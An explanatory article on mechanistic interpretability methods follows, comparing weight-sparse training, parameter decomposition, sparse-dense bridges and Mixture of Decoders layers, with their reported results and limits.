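The main argument for weight-sparse training is that researchers can study the weights directly, without a learned decomposition whose objective might shape the result. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the results then describe individual parameters, which is useful for editing a specific part of a model.

One of their examples is a neuron in Gao and colleagues' model that responds mainly to numbers. Their method produced a separate rule for each of the neuron's only nine nonzero input weights. Some rules concern one-digit numbers and others two-digit or three-digit ones, so the weights show how the neuron builds a general response from more specific ones, without anyone having to choose a new set of directions.

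However, the argument applies only to the list of weights. The search for a task's circuit can still go wrong, as Drori's experiments showed. Weight-sparse training also affects what the model learns, so although the weights are the model's own, the model may not work like the dense ones that people want to understand.

The main argument for parameter decomposition is that it works on existing models. It also makes fewer assumptions about their computations than some alternatives. A transcoder replaces a layer with a much wider one, which could compute things that the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues note that any combination of VPD's components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. This limits how a decomposition can go wrong, but it does not guarantee that the components are the ones the model uses.

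Bushnaq and colleagues also say that parameter decomposition can readily be applied to any architecture. If so, it could be applied to a mixture of experts, including its attention layers, and might show which parts of a selected expert matter. This would be a demanding test because OLMoE has 3,072 expert matrices, while the model that VPD decomposed has only 24 matrices in total. Removing a piece in one layer could also change which experts the router selects in later layers, and such abrupt changes might make the decomposition harder to train.

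### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues tried to use a weight-sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model alongside a fixed dense model and connect the two with *bridges*, one before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

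Besides minimising the usual loss for predicting text, the training aims to make the translations accurate in both directions and to preserve the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other. If this works, a change to one readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a change in the dense model's activations. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model and a different four-layer sparse model for each task.

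- *Closing a string.* They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they moved a channel that records the type of quotation mark towards its value for a single one, then passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.
- *Ending a line.* The code `while True` needs a colon after it, while `return True` needs a new line. One channel in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while". Moving it towards its `while True` value made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

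These tests show that some of the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that influence the dense model. The dense model may still reach its answers by different steps, since two models could represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways but compute it differently. The researchers picked the channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

Results from a related method give some reason for caution. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compared the attention connections in a sparsified GPT-2 with the strongest ones in the original model and found an overlap of only 40–50%. This was above chance, but the sparse model had clearly reorganised part of the computation. That study did not aim to preserve the original circuits, whereas bridges train the two models' activations to correspond, so the overlap might be higher with bridges, though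 nobody seems to have measured it.

Even a faithful bridge would not reduce the compute that sparse training requires. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training bridged models only on narrow kinds of text, such as those involving deception or refusals. They think this could help in arguing that a model is safe, even if it doesn't fully explain the model.

### Turning a dense layer into experts

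A dense model can also acquire something like experts after training. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaces a feed-forward layer with a *Mixture of Decoders*, which contains tens of thousands of small variations on one shared layer and is trained to reproduce the original layer's output.

The new layer first computes a list of neuron values z, as an ordinary layer does. A shared matrix D converts these values into an output, and each expert n has a list of multipliers cₙ, one for each entry of that output. A gate gives a few experts nonzero weights aₙ, and the result is

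(Σₙ aₙ cₙ) ∗ (D z)

where ∗ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the shared matrix gives (4, 2, 1), and the gate selects two experts with weights of 1 and multipliers of (2, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 3, 1). The combined multipliers are (2.5, 4, 1.5), so the output is (10, 8, 1.5).

Sharing D saves storage. The version for one layer of GPT-2 Small has 21,490 experts. Giving each its own output matrix would take about 51 billion weights, whereas the shared matrix and the multipliers take about 19 million.

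Each expert in a Mixture of Decoders can still produce a wide range of outputs, because it can use as many directions as the shared matrix allows if none of its multipliers is zero. A transcoder with 32 active features can only output combinations of 32 fixed directions (plus a constant). In tests on four models with up to three billion parameters, Mixture of Decoders layers raised the loss less than transcoders did for every number of active units tested.

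Oldfield and colleagues also checked whether the experts had recognisable roles. Single experts detected known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, about as well as single transcoder features did. Strengthening one expert during generation often gave the text a common theme, and results for transcoders were similar.

But 32 active experts are a longer explanation than 32 active transcoder features, because every token uses all the neurons and the whole shared matrix, and the list of experts does not show which neurons or parts of the matrix matter. Oldfield and colleagues also found that the layers tend to learn one expert that applies a common transformation to all tokens, like the shared experts in some language models. The method therefore gains accuracy partly by leaving more of the computation dense and unexplained. It covers only feed-forward layers, and the gate adds some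 computation whenever the model runs.

### Experts with sparse weights

Routing and weight sparsity could also be combined from the start of training. Gao and colleagues propose mixtures of experts whose weights are mostly zero, partly because they hope this would make sparse models more efficient.

Their other reason concerns superposition. They found that sparse weights let a model have more active neurons at once before the neurons become polysemantic. They suggest routing could similarly let a model have more nonzero weights before its computations start to overlap, because the model would not use every weight on every token.

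For example, suppose a model had 80 million nonzero expert weights and ran 8 of 64 experts in each layer. Only about 10 million of those weights would run on a given token, which is within the range where Gao and colleagues have kept models interpretable. The list of active weights would also change with the input, unlike in an ordinary weight-sparse model.

Gao and colleagues did not test the proposal, and it could fail. If each expert handled many unrelated kinds of text, its few weights might have to serve all of them. Load balancing could also split a computation among several experts, so people would have to find and understand several copies of the same circuit.
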